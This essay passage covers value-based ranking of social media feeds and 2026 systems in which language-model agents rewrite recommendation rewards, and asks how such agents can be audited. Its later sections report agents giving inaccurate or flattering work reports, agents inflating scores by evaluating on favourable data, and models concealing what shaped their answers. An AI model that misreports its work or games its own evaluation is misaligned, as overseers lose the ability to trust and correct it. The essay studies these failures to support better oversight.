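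The first instruction doesn't mention politics, but it narrowed the range of political views near the top of the list. With two of the models, it also moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up for viewers who had watched such videos before. The third model, given the same instruction, did not do this. It was also the model that most often declined openly partisan requests, so its maker's training had probably added a value judgement that an auditor would miss by reading only the instruction.

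The second instruction greatly reduced problematic videos with all three models. Its rankings suited viewers' interests less well than the first instruction's but better than YouTube's. The study did not test the new lists on viewers. The results also depend on what counts as problematic. The two people who labelled a sample of 300 videos agreed only moderately, and 38% of the videos that the study's automatic labeller flagged were not problematic according to the final human labels.

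### Who should choose

Letting each user choose is the easiest option to defend when the choice affects only that user. If someone wants more nature and less status in their feed, nobody else has grounds to object. But a user can ask for constant attacks on an opposing political party, and some of the harm falls on people in that party. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down, for instance to a range around what the whole population chooses. That protects against feeds with no opposing values, but someone has to set the range.

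People affected by a ranking could help to set it. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, 21 people attended three workshops on search rankings at a Scottish university in late 2025. Before using the system, they said results should be relevant, accurate, unbiased and free of commercial influence. They then searched for "famous doctor" with a neural ranker, which scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of relevance. Participants agreed the results suited the query, but noticed that most of the doctors were men and many were European, which the relevance score does not measure. They also wanted to know where the articles came from and to be able to contest the order. One participant compared filters at the end of the process to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

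The workshops also showed that such groups can miss manipulation. For the last task, the organisers had tampered with an unrelated person's biography so that it appeared among the top five results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. Participants had come to trust the ranker by then, and they accepted the results until the organisers repeatedly asked them to look more closely. A group like this is good at saying what matters and what an expert's measure leaves out, but it needs specialists' help to find manipulation. The participants were also 21 volunteers from a campus mailing list, so they can't represent the public.

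A public body has a better claim to speak for everyone and can act on harms to people outside the conversation, but it also has more power to abuse. A government that could set the weight that a whole country's feeds give to tradition or obedience would have a propaganda tool, so a public body should set limits on harm but not decide the order of the feed.

Companies make most of these choices at present. Only they can, for example, apply values when first selecting candidate items instead of re-ranking items already selected for engagement. But they tend to decide what to launch based on engagement. A sensible division of responsibility would let users set their own weights within limits that affected groups help define and a public body enforces, with the company publishing both the weights and the limits.

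Publication matters because users seldom notice a change in ranking. About three quarters of the participants in the X experiment said the extension had made no difference to their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team had been careful not to remove any posts because of possible concerns about censorship, but most people would not see a post 150 places down. The participants had agreed to take part in a study. If a platform made its users warmer towards their opponents without telling them, it would be changing their preferences without their consent, even if it meant well.

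### Scores that stand in for values

Researchers who replace engagement with values still need a proxy, because a ranking system can use "compassion" only as a model's score. The Challenge's organisers, for example, had planned to reward nuance, but dropped that score when they found it mostly tracked comment length. If they had not checked, they would have promoted long comments and reported the result as an effect of nuance. But they did not systematically validate the model used to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

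The weights on these scores are as much a matter of judgement as Facebook's points for comments. The ranking that moved toxic posts down used

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Suppose an angry but compassionate post, such as a campaigner might well write about an injustice, scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.8 for toxicity. A bland post scores 0.3 for bridging and zero for toxicity, and no other penalties apply. With a weight of one half on toxicity, the bland post ranks higher, 0.3 to 0.2, but if the weight were a quarter, the angry post would rank higher, 0.4 to 0.3.

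Diverse Approval required a different judgement, about how to combine two groups' ratings. A language model rated each post from 1 to 5 for each party, and the lower rating determined the post's rank. A post rated 5 and 2 therefore ranks below one rated 3 and 3, despite its higher total. This rule demotes posts that only one side likes, but it also favours posts that neither side likes strongly.

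On the 19 values, the language model's ratings were on average slightly closer to the consensus of human raters than a single person's were. But people often disagree about which values a post expresses, and a user who sets a slider wants the feed to follow their own reading of "respect", not the average one.

### Short trials and writers who adapt

Altering feeds for seven days can show how users react at first, but not whether they form new habits. The Challenge lasted six months, but three of its rankings started on Facebook only on 21 October, about twelve weeks before the final survey began. The organisers cite industry experience that users take roughly three months to adjust, and therefore think they measured lasting effects. However, when Facebook tested removing quality terms, the effect on use reversed between one month and two years, so three months may not always be enough.

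Trials of this kind cannot show how writers would respond to a new ranking. A few thousand readers with altered feeds are too few for a politician or publisher to notice, and both groups in the experiment read posts written for the platform's existing ranking. Stray and colleagues expect adaptation to strengthen their results, because journalists and politicians would write more constructively if that brought them more readers. Evidence from Facebook supports the premise that writers adapt, since one Polish party said it had made its posts more negative in response to the platform's 2018 change.

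But writers adapt to the score, not to the value it is meant to measure. If a large platform had used the nuance score, writers could have raised theirs by padding their comments. Equally simple tampering worked in the search workshops, where the organisers moved the biography from 17th place into the top five by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. A ranking that rewards compassion would give writers a reason to be kind, but also to learn which phrases the model wrongly scores as kind. To find out which they do, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or community, so that its writers had an audience worth adapting to, and then have people as well as the scoring model judge what they wrote.

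## Language-model agents rewrite the ranking objective, 2026

In the re-ranking experiments, people chose the values and a language model scored posts against them. In 2026, several large companies described systems in which language models also help decide what a ranking should reward. Engineers call such a system an agent if the model can query data, edit code and launch tests without a person directing each step. An agent can rewrite the ranking formula, whereas Bayesian optimisation only adjusts the numbers in a formula that engineers have written.

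YouTube has published the most detailed account of agents that rewrite a ranking objective. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents running on Google's Gemini models that improve the ranking of videos on YouTube's watch page.

### Training a ranker and choosing its reward

Wang and colleagues divide the task into two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is to train a ranking model:

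θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

Here θ stands for the model's learned parameters and D for the logged data. Φ is the configuration, which includes the training method, the structure of the neural network and the reward. L is the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the reward. The outer problem is to find the best configuration:

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

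M stands for the target metrics, which YouTube can measure only by showing the trained model's recommendations to users. G stands for quantities that must stay within a limit C, such as the cost of training.

Suppose one reward gives a point for every click, and another gives a point only if the viewer stays for ten minutes. YouTube could train a good model on either. The model trained on clicks may have a lower training loss just because clicks are easier to predict, so the loss can't show which reward is better. To find out, YouTube has to test both models on users and look at M.

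Both problems contain a value judgement. The reward defines what counts as a good recommendation, and M defines what counts as a good result for YouTube. The agents can change the reward, but people set the target metrics.

### Two agents and a shared journal

YouTube divides the work between two agents. The Offline Agent begins a new run each day and wakes every five minutes to propose changes, schedule training jobs and score the results on logged data. The Online Agent runs once a day. It ranks all the candidates so far, sends the best to live tests, stops testing candidates that have dropped in the ranking, and collects the results.

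Both agents work from an Experiment Journal, which lists every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results. Each proposal is a short change to the current configuration, so about 100 past entries fit into a prompt. The history strongly influences what the agent proposes. In a test on choosing a training method, an agent with the full history averaged a score of −0.84 and an agent with no history averaged 1.05, where lower is better. An auditor trying to explain a proposal would therefore need the journal as it stood at the time.

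One of the Offline Agent's three roles is to edit the reward. In that role, it first queries user logs for patterns. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that people watch shared videos for longer. The agent then rewrites the code that calculates the reward, trains a model on the new version and scores the model with an offline proxy, such as how well its predictions match actual long watches.

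The example shows how an agent can turn a fact about the logs into a value judgement. People may well watch shared videos for longer, but an agent that adds credit for sharing for that reason assumes that longer watching is better. It also assumes that sharing a video to mock it is as good a sign as sharing it with a friend who will enjoy it.

### The new reward factor

The agent's main discovery was a factor that multiplies the existing reward:

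old reward = (A + B) × C

new reward = N × (A + B) × C

N = max(f, 1 − max(0, x)/d)

The paper describes the new signal as indicating "whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site" but omits the other details. In the published code, dots replace the parts labelled x, f and d here, and the names of the older terms are also placeholders.

The form of the code still shows that, if f is a fixed minimum and d is positive, the reward falls steadily as x rises until it reaches the minimum. With invented values of d = 10 and f = 0.2, a watch worth 5 points falls to 3 points when x is 4, and to 1 point when x is 8 or more. If x is missing, the code treats it as zero and the watch gets full credit.

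If x measures inactivity, the factor would reduce the credit for a video that keeps playing after the viewer falls asleep, which seems sensible. It would also reduce the credit for a concert that someone plays while cooking, though that person may enjoy it as much as anyone. An auditor would need to find out what x measures, then ask viewers in both situations whether they were glad the video was on.

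The agents also tuned four existing settings in the reward. The table gives the effects of both changes in live tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The surface is the part of YouTube where the test took place.

| Change to the reward | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New factor | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Four settings tuned | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

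Engineers had tuned those settings by hand for several months without finding a combination that improved both metrics. The agent found one in two weeks. It had no offline score for this task, so it could learn only from tests on users.

The gains are small, as most gains on a mature system are. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches of the previous six months on the YouTube-level metric, and 73% on the surface-level one. The paper doesn't name either metric, so readers can tell that the new rewards helped YouTube towards its targets but not whether viewers were better off.

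People are now required only to give the Offline Agent an initial research idea and to review the metrics from the live tests. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, up from between one and ten when engineers did the work.

### One assumption from the target to the feed

YouTube's 2012 ranking assumed that longer viewing is better, and the same assumption could enter this system at several points. Suppose a viewer is grateful for a four-minute guide to fixing a tap but regrets watching a 25-minute quarrel between two YouTubers. If a long watch means ten minutes or more, only the quarrel counts.

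The table follows the assumption through the system. The records are those that Wang and colleagues describe.

| Layer | How the assumption could enter | Record | What an auditor could still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target metrics | The most important metric rises with viewing time | The prompt, which lists the metrics in order | Who chose the order, and on what evidence? |
| Guardrail | No limit covers regretted viewing | The prompt, which states the limits | Which harms have no metric? |
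| Offline proxy | Models that predict long watches score higher | Scores in the journal | Do viewers value long watches more than short ones? |
| Edited reward | The agent adds credit for signs of a long watch | The code change and a brief explanation | Does the new signal mean the same for every kind of viewer? |
| Trained ranker | The model gives the quarrel a higher value than the guide | A saved version of the model | Which kinds of video gained and lost? |
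| Feed | The quarrel appears first | Metrics from the live test | Did the people who saw it want it? |

The live test can correct a bad offline proxy only if it measures something different. If the proxy rewards long watches and the main target metric also rises with viewing time, the quarrel video will do well on both measures, and the journal will record two positive results that rest on the same untested assumption.

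The prompt also lists the target metrics "in order of importance" without saying how much of one is worth how much of another. Suppose candidate X changes the first metric by +0.05% and the second by −0.20%, while candidate Y changes them by +0.04% and +0.10%. X wins if the first metric always takes priority, but Y wins by 0.18 to −0.10 if the first metric counts double. Pinterest's staff had to choose a number, α, to settle such cases, but here the language model can settle them differently from one day to the next.

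The guardrail is also a sentence in the Online Agent's prompt, an instruction to keep an unnamed third metric from rising by more than 1%. YouTube's Automated Constraint Targeting calculates weights that meet a guardrail. A language model following an instruction may misjudge whether a candidate will meet the guardrail, so the people who review the live results have to check whether it does.

The Offline Agent must explain each proposal, but the Online Agent's required output has only two fields, the name of the configuration and the change. The journal can therefore show what the Online Agent chose to test on users, but not necessarily why.

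### How much other companies let agents change

Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos, uses agents to set the weights that combine its models' predictions. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. One agent proposes settings with a hypothesis for each, and a second criticises the proposals and selects the best. A third prepares live tests, which a person must review before they start. New weights in the main ranking formula raised two unnamed engagement metrics by 0.62% and 0.19%. In a separate task, new diversity settings raised a diversity metric by 3.43% without lowering engagement.

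Two more agents manage the system's memory. One removes any candidate that scores worse than another on every metric, which saves space but can destroy evidence. Suppose one set of weights raises engagement by 0.6% and diversity by 0.1%, and another raises them by 0.5% and 0.05%. The system would discard the second set, even if its users were happier in some way that neither metric captured. An auditor who later wanted to ask those users could do so only if the company had kept the results elsewhere.

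The memory also turns past results into rules. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the system records the lesson that raising a diversity penalty too far reduces engagement. It adds such lessons to its instructions and narrows the range of settings that later agents may try. A judgement that the lost engagement mattered more than the added diversity can become a limit on future experiments, although nobody decided that it should. The limit may remain even if the company later gives diversity more importance. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), on agents in business workflows, recommends recording which decisions depend on each rule or fact, so that staff can find outdated decisions when a rule or fact changes.

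*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba and intended for "human-free operation". A research agent reads outside papers and past results and proposes a change to the recommender. A code agent makes the change and trains the new model. Every five rounds, another agent turns the results into general rules. People still chose the measure of success, which was mainly whether the model could pick out the items users went on to interact with. In a seven-day live test on an advertising platform, the resulting model raised revenue by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%.

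One of the agents' rules shows how a technical improvement can carry a value assumption. A recommender learns partly from negative examples, which are items it should score low for a given user. Under the rule, when progress stalls, the system should stop choosing these examples at random and choose popular items more often. In effect, this treats not interacting with a popular product as stronger evidence of a user's lack of interest than not interacting with an obscure one. That is plausible if the user saw the popular product and ignored it, but not if the user never saw it. The rule produced the largest gain of any round, 2.31% on one accuracy measure. It lists the three earlier experiments that support it, so an auditor could trace its origin.

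Engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou chose a much narrower system for its shopping feed. In *SR-Agent*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let agents adjust only the rules that run after the ranking model, such as limits on similar products. The agents can make four types of change, each within set bounds. For example, they can move the threshold at which two products count as similar by at most 0.15 in either direction, in steps of 0.01. They can't write code for the live system or alter what the ranking model optimises. Yang and colleagues describe this as "trading expressive power for auditability".

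Each change has to pass four checks: a retest on the faulty pages that prompted it, a replay of past traffic, review by a person, and a live test. If the change breaks a guardrail in the live test, the system reverses it. In a month-long test, orders rose by 0.71% and the variety of product categories people clicked on rose by 0.48%.

An auditor can read every permitted change in a short table, which is an advantage over free-form code. But the bounds apply to each update, so the auditor should also check how far a series of updates has moved a setting. The agent that decides which pages are faulty also makes an important value judgement that the table doesn't show. It takes the shopper's point of view and looks for repetition and fatigue. It found 142 faulty pages in a sample of 500, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of its findings. However, the reviewers were not the shoppers, and someone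 comparing massagers may want to see three similar ones together.

Kuaishou's main app has a broader system with more flexible guardrails. *AgentX* (2026) reports that three agent workers turned 374 ideas into ten changes ready for launch in three weeks, and that the time people spent in the app rose by 0.561%. The system combines several business objectives into one score. It blocks changes that cause a severe fall in a guardrail metric, but people can approve a change that causes a moderate fall if the gain is large enough. This avoids rejecting good changes because of noise. But an auditor can't rely on the published limit, so they have to see the weights in the combined score and the list of exceptions.

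### What an audit could use

Agents produce several kinds of evidence that an auditor could use, and a company could add others. The table shows how much of this evidence the published systems provide.

| Evidence | What it could show | Tried so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned rewards and code | What changed, when, and with what result | Yes, at Meta; YouTube and Alibaba also record each change |
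| The agents' written explanations | What an agent gave as its reason | Yes, at YouTube, Google Discover and Alibaba, but without a reported test of whether they give the real reason |
| Replay with altered targets | How far the outcome depends on the company's choice of target | No published case; Kuaishou replays tasks with altered agent instructions |
| Surveys that the agents never see | Whether users think the feed has improved | No published case |

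Meta has the best-documented version history. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, describe agents that improve the ranking of search suggestions. People set the objective:

error = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

The two errors measure how badly the model predicts whether people click and what they do afterwards. Over 31 days the agents completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 changes, including new weights on the actions that the model learns to predict. Meta stores each kept change separately, so engineers can rebuild the final model one step at a time and trace every reported number to a training run.

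Such a log would make it easy to test other targets. Suppose a change reduced the downstream error by 0.003 and increased the click error by 0.003. Under Meta's weights of 0.7 for downstream actions and 0.3 for clicks, the total error would fall by 0.0021 − 0.0009 = 0.0012, enough for the agents to accept the change. If the weights were 0.4 for downstream actions and 0.6 for clicks, the total would rise by 0.0006 and the agents would reject it. An auditor could recalculate all 1,097 decisions in this way and report which ones depended on the 0.7 weight.

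This would show which changes the agents would have kept, but not what they would have proposed under a different objective. Because each accepted change affects what the agents try next, Meta could find that out only by repeating the whole search, which took about 360,000 GPU-hours. A shorter run from the same starting point may be a practical compromise. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, says an agent's records are useful for an audit only if an independent party can reproduce the run behind them. By that standard, a log that only Meta can replay is of limited use to outsiders.

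Surveys could test the targets themselves, if the agents have no access to the answers. YouTube's paper lists survey responses among the roughly 100 signals and combinations its agents can consider for the reward. Once an agent optimises for the answers to a survey question, those answers are no longer an independent check. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites a similar problem in research by Zhong and colleagues. Agents that scored their own scientific models inflated the results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data, so the researchers had a separate agent score each model on data set aside for testing.

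The difficulty with surveys is that each agent-made change has such a small effect. A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers needed in each of two groups as

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of satisfied users and d is the difference to detect. If 70% of viewers are satisfied, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 34,000 answers per group. Detecting a relative change of 0.05%, the size of YouTube's gains, would take about 27 million. Surveying people after each change is therefore hopeless. A company could instead survey users at the end of a six-month holdback test that withheld all the agents' changes from one group. At a response rate of 2%, detecting a one-point difference would mean sending about 1.7 million surveys to each group, which a platform of YouTube's size could manage.

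### Do agents keep better records than engineers?

Defenders of these systems can point out that engineers left poor records. Facebook's reasons for the weight on angry reactions, for example, came out only through a leak. An Alibaba memory entry always contains the hypothesis, the code change, a summary of the training log, the results and a verdict, and the system keeps entries for failures as well as successes. Kuaishou's verdicts also include the statistical method and any caveats. These logs are clearly better than the records Facebook's staff left for finding out what changed, when and with what measured effect.

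They are less useful for judging whether the change was good for anyone. Facebook's employees noted things that the ranking metrics didn't capture, such as users in Myanmar taking a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. An agent with only the metrics would have recorded the extra reactions as a gain. Google Discover's critic objects to proposals, but it judges them against the same objectives as the agent that made them.

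Meta's experience supports this. Its first agents optimised a measure of click prediction that gave too much credit for obvious results, and engineers had to notice the problem and replace the measure. The later model raised the number of searches by 0.23% but also made the page appear more slowly, which the agents' objective didn't take into account. People may search more because search is useful or because their first attempt failed, and no one could tell which from even a perfect log of the agents' work.

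People's decisions may also go unrecorded. The agents' log begins after someone has chosen the target metrics and ends before someone approves the launch. During Kuaishou's exceptions and YouTube's final reviews, a person can still decide that a gain doesn't justify its drawbacks. An auditor needs the reasons for those decisions at least as much as the agents' hypotheses. In *AutoLR* (2026), engineers keep control over which candidates enter live tests and which go to all users, so they can record their reasons at both points.

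Careful review gets harder as agents run more experiments. If they run 100 a week, reviewers may look only at the headline metrics. In software engineering, *Soei* (2026) found that about one in four episodes in which agents changed code ended without verification, even though a person was there at the end of each. Other agents could help with the review. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that turn the history of an automated research project into a timeline of hypotheses, results and code changes.

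### Does the explanation give the real reason?

An agent's explanation may be wrong about what the agent did or why it did it. Errors about what it did are common, and an auditor can check for them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases, where the agent had admitted an error, most of the claims overstated the agent's success. Their automatic detector, which compares a report with the log, scored 93% on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports.

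Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied the same collection of coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* and found that the agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, but the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. An auditor should therefore treat the automatic log as the evidence and the agent's account as a guide to it. Both studies cover general programming, so the error rate for agents that edit rewards could be higher or lower.

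Auditors can't tell from a log whether the second kind of error occurred, because the log doesn't record why the model preferred one edit to another. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that produce their answers, so their explanations are unlikely to be real introspection. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. A reward agent's explanation for adding a new signal could likewise be that it captures satisfaction, when the agent picked it because similar edits had scored well in the journal.

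An auditor with access to the system could test an agent's explanation by removing the reason it gave. Suppose the agent proposes credit for sharing and cites a query showing that people watch shared videos for longer. The auditor would run the agent 20 times with that result in the prompt and 20 times without it, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the agent proposes the credit in 18 runs with the result and 17 without, the result made little difference and the explanation is doubtful. If it proposes the credit in only 3 of the runs without the result, the explanation has good support. None of the companies reports such a test.

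Engineers, like agents, give reasons after the fact. An agent is easier to examine in one respect, because an auditor can run it 20 times on the same decision, provided the company has kept the model, the prompt and the journal from the day the decision was made.

The agent's real reason matters when an auditor wants to predict what the agent will propose next, or to find out whether it has learned to exploit a flaw in a metric. It matters less for judging YouTube's new factor. For that, the auditor mainly needs to know whether viewers get less from videos they watch passively, and can ask viewers directly. The company should have asked them before launch, and the person who approved the change should be able to give the answer. Li and colleagues call for companies to log every experiment and decision, and to make people explicitly accountable for what their agents produce.
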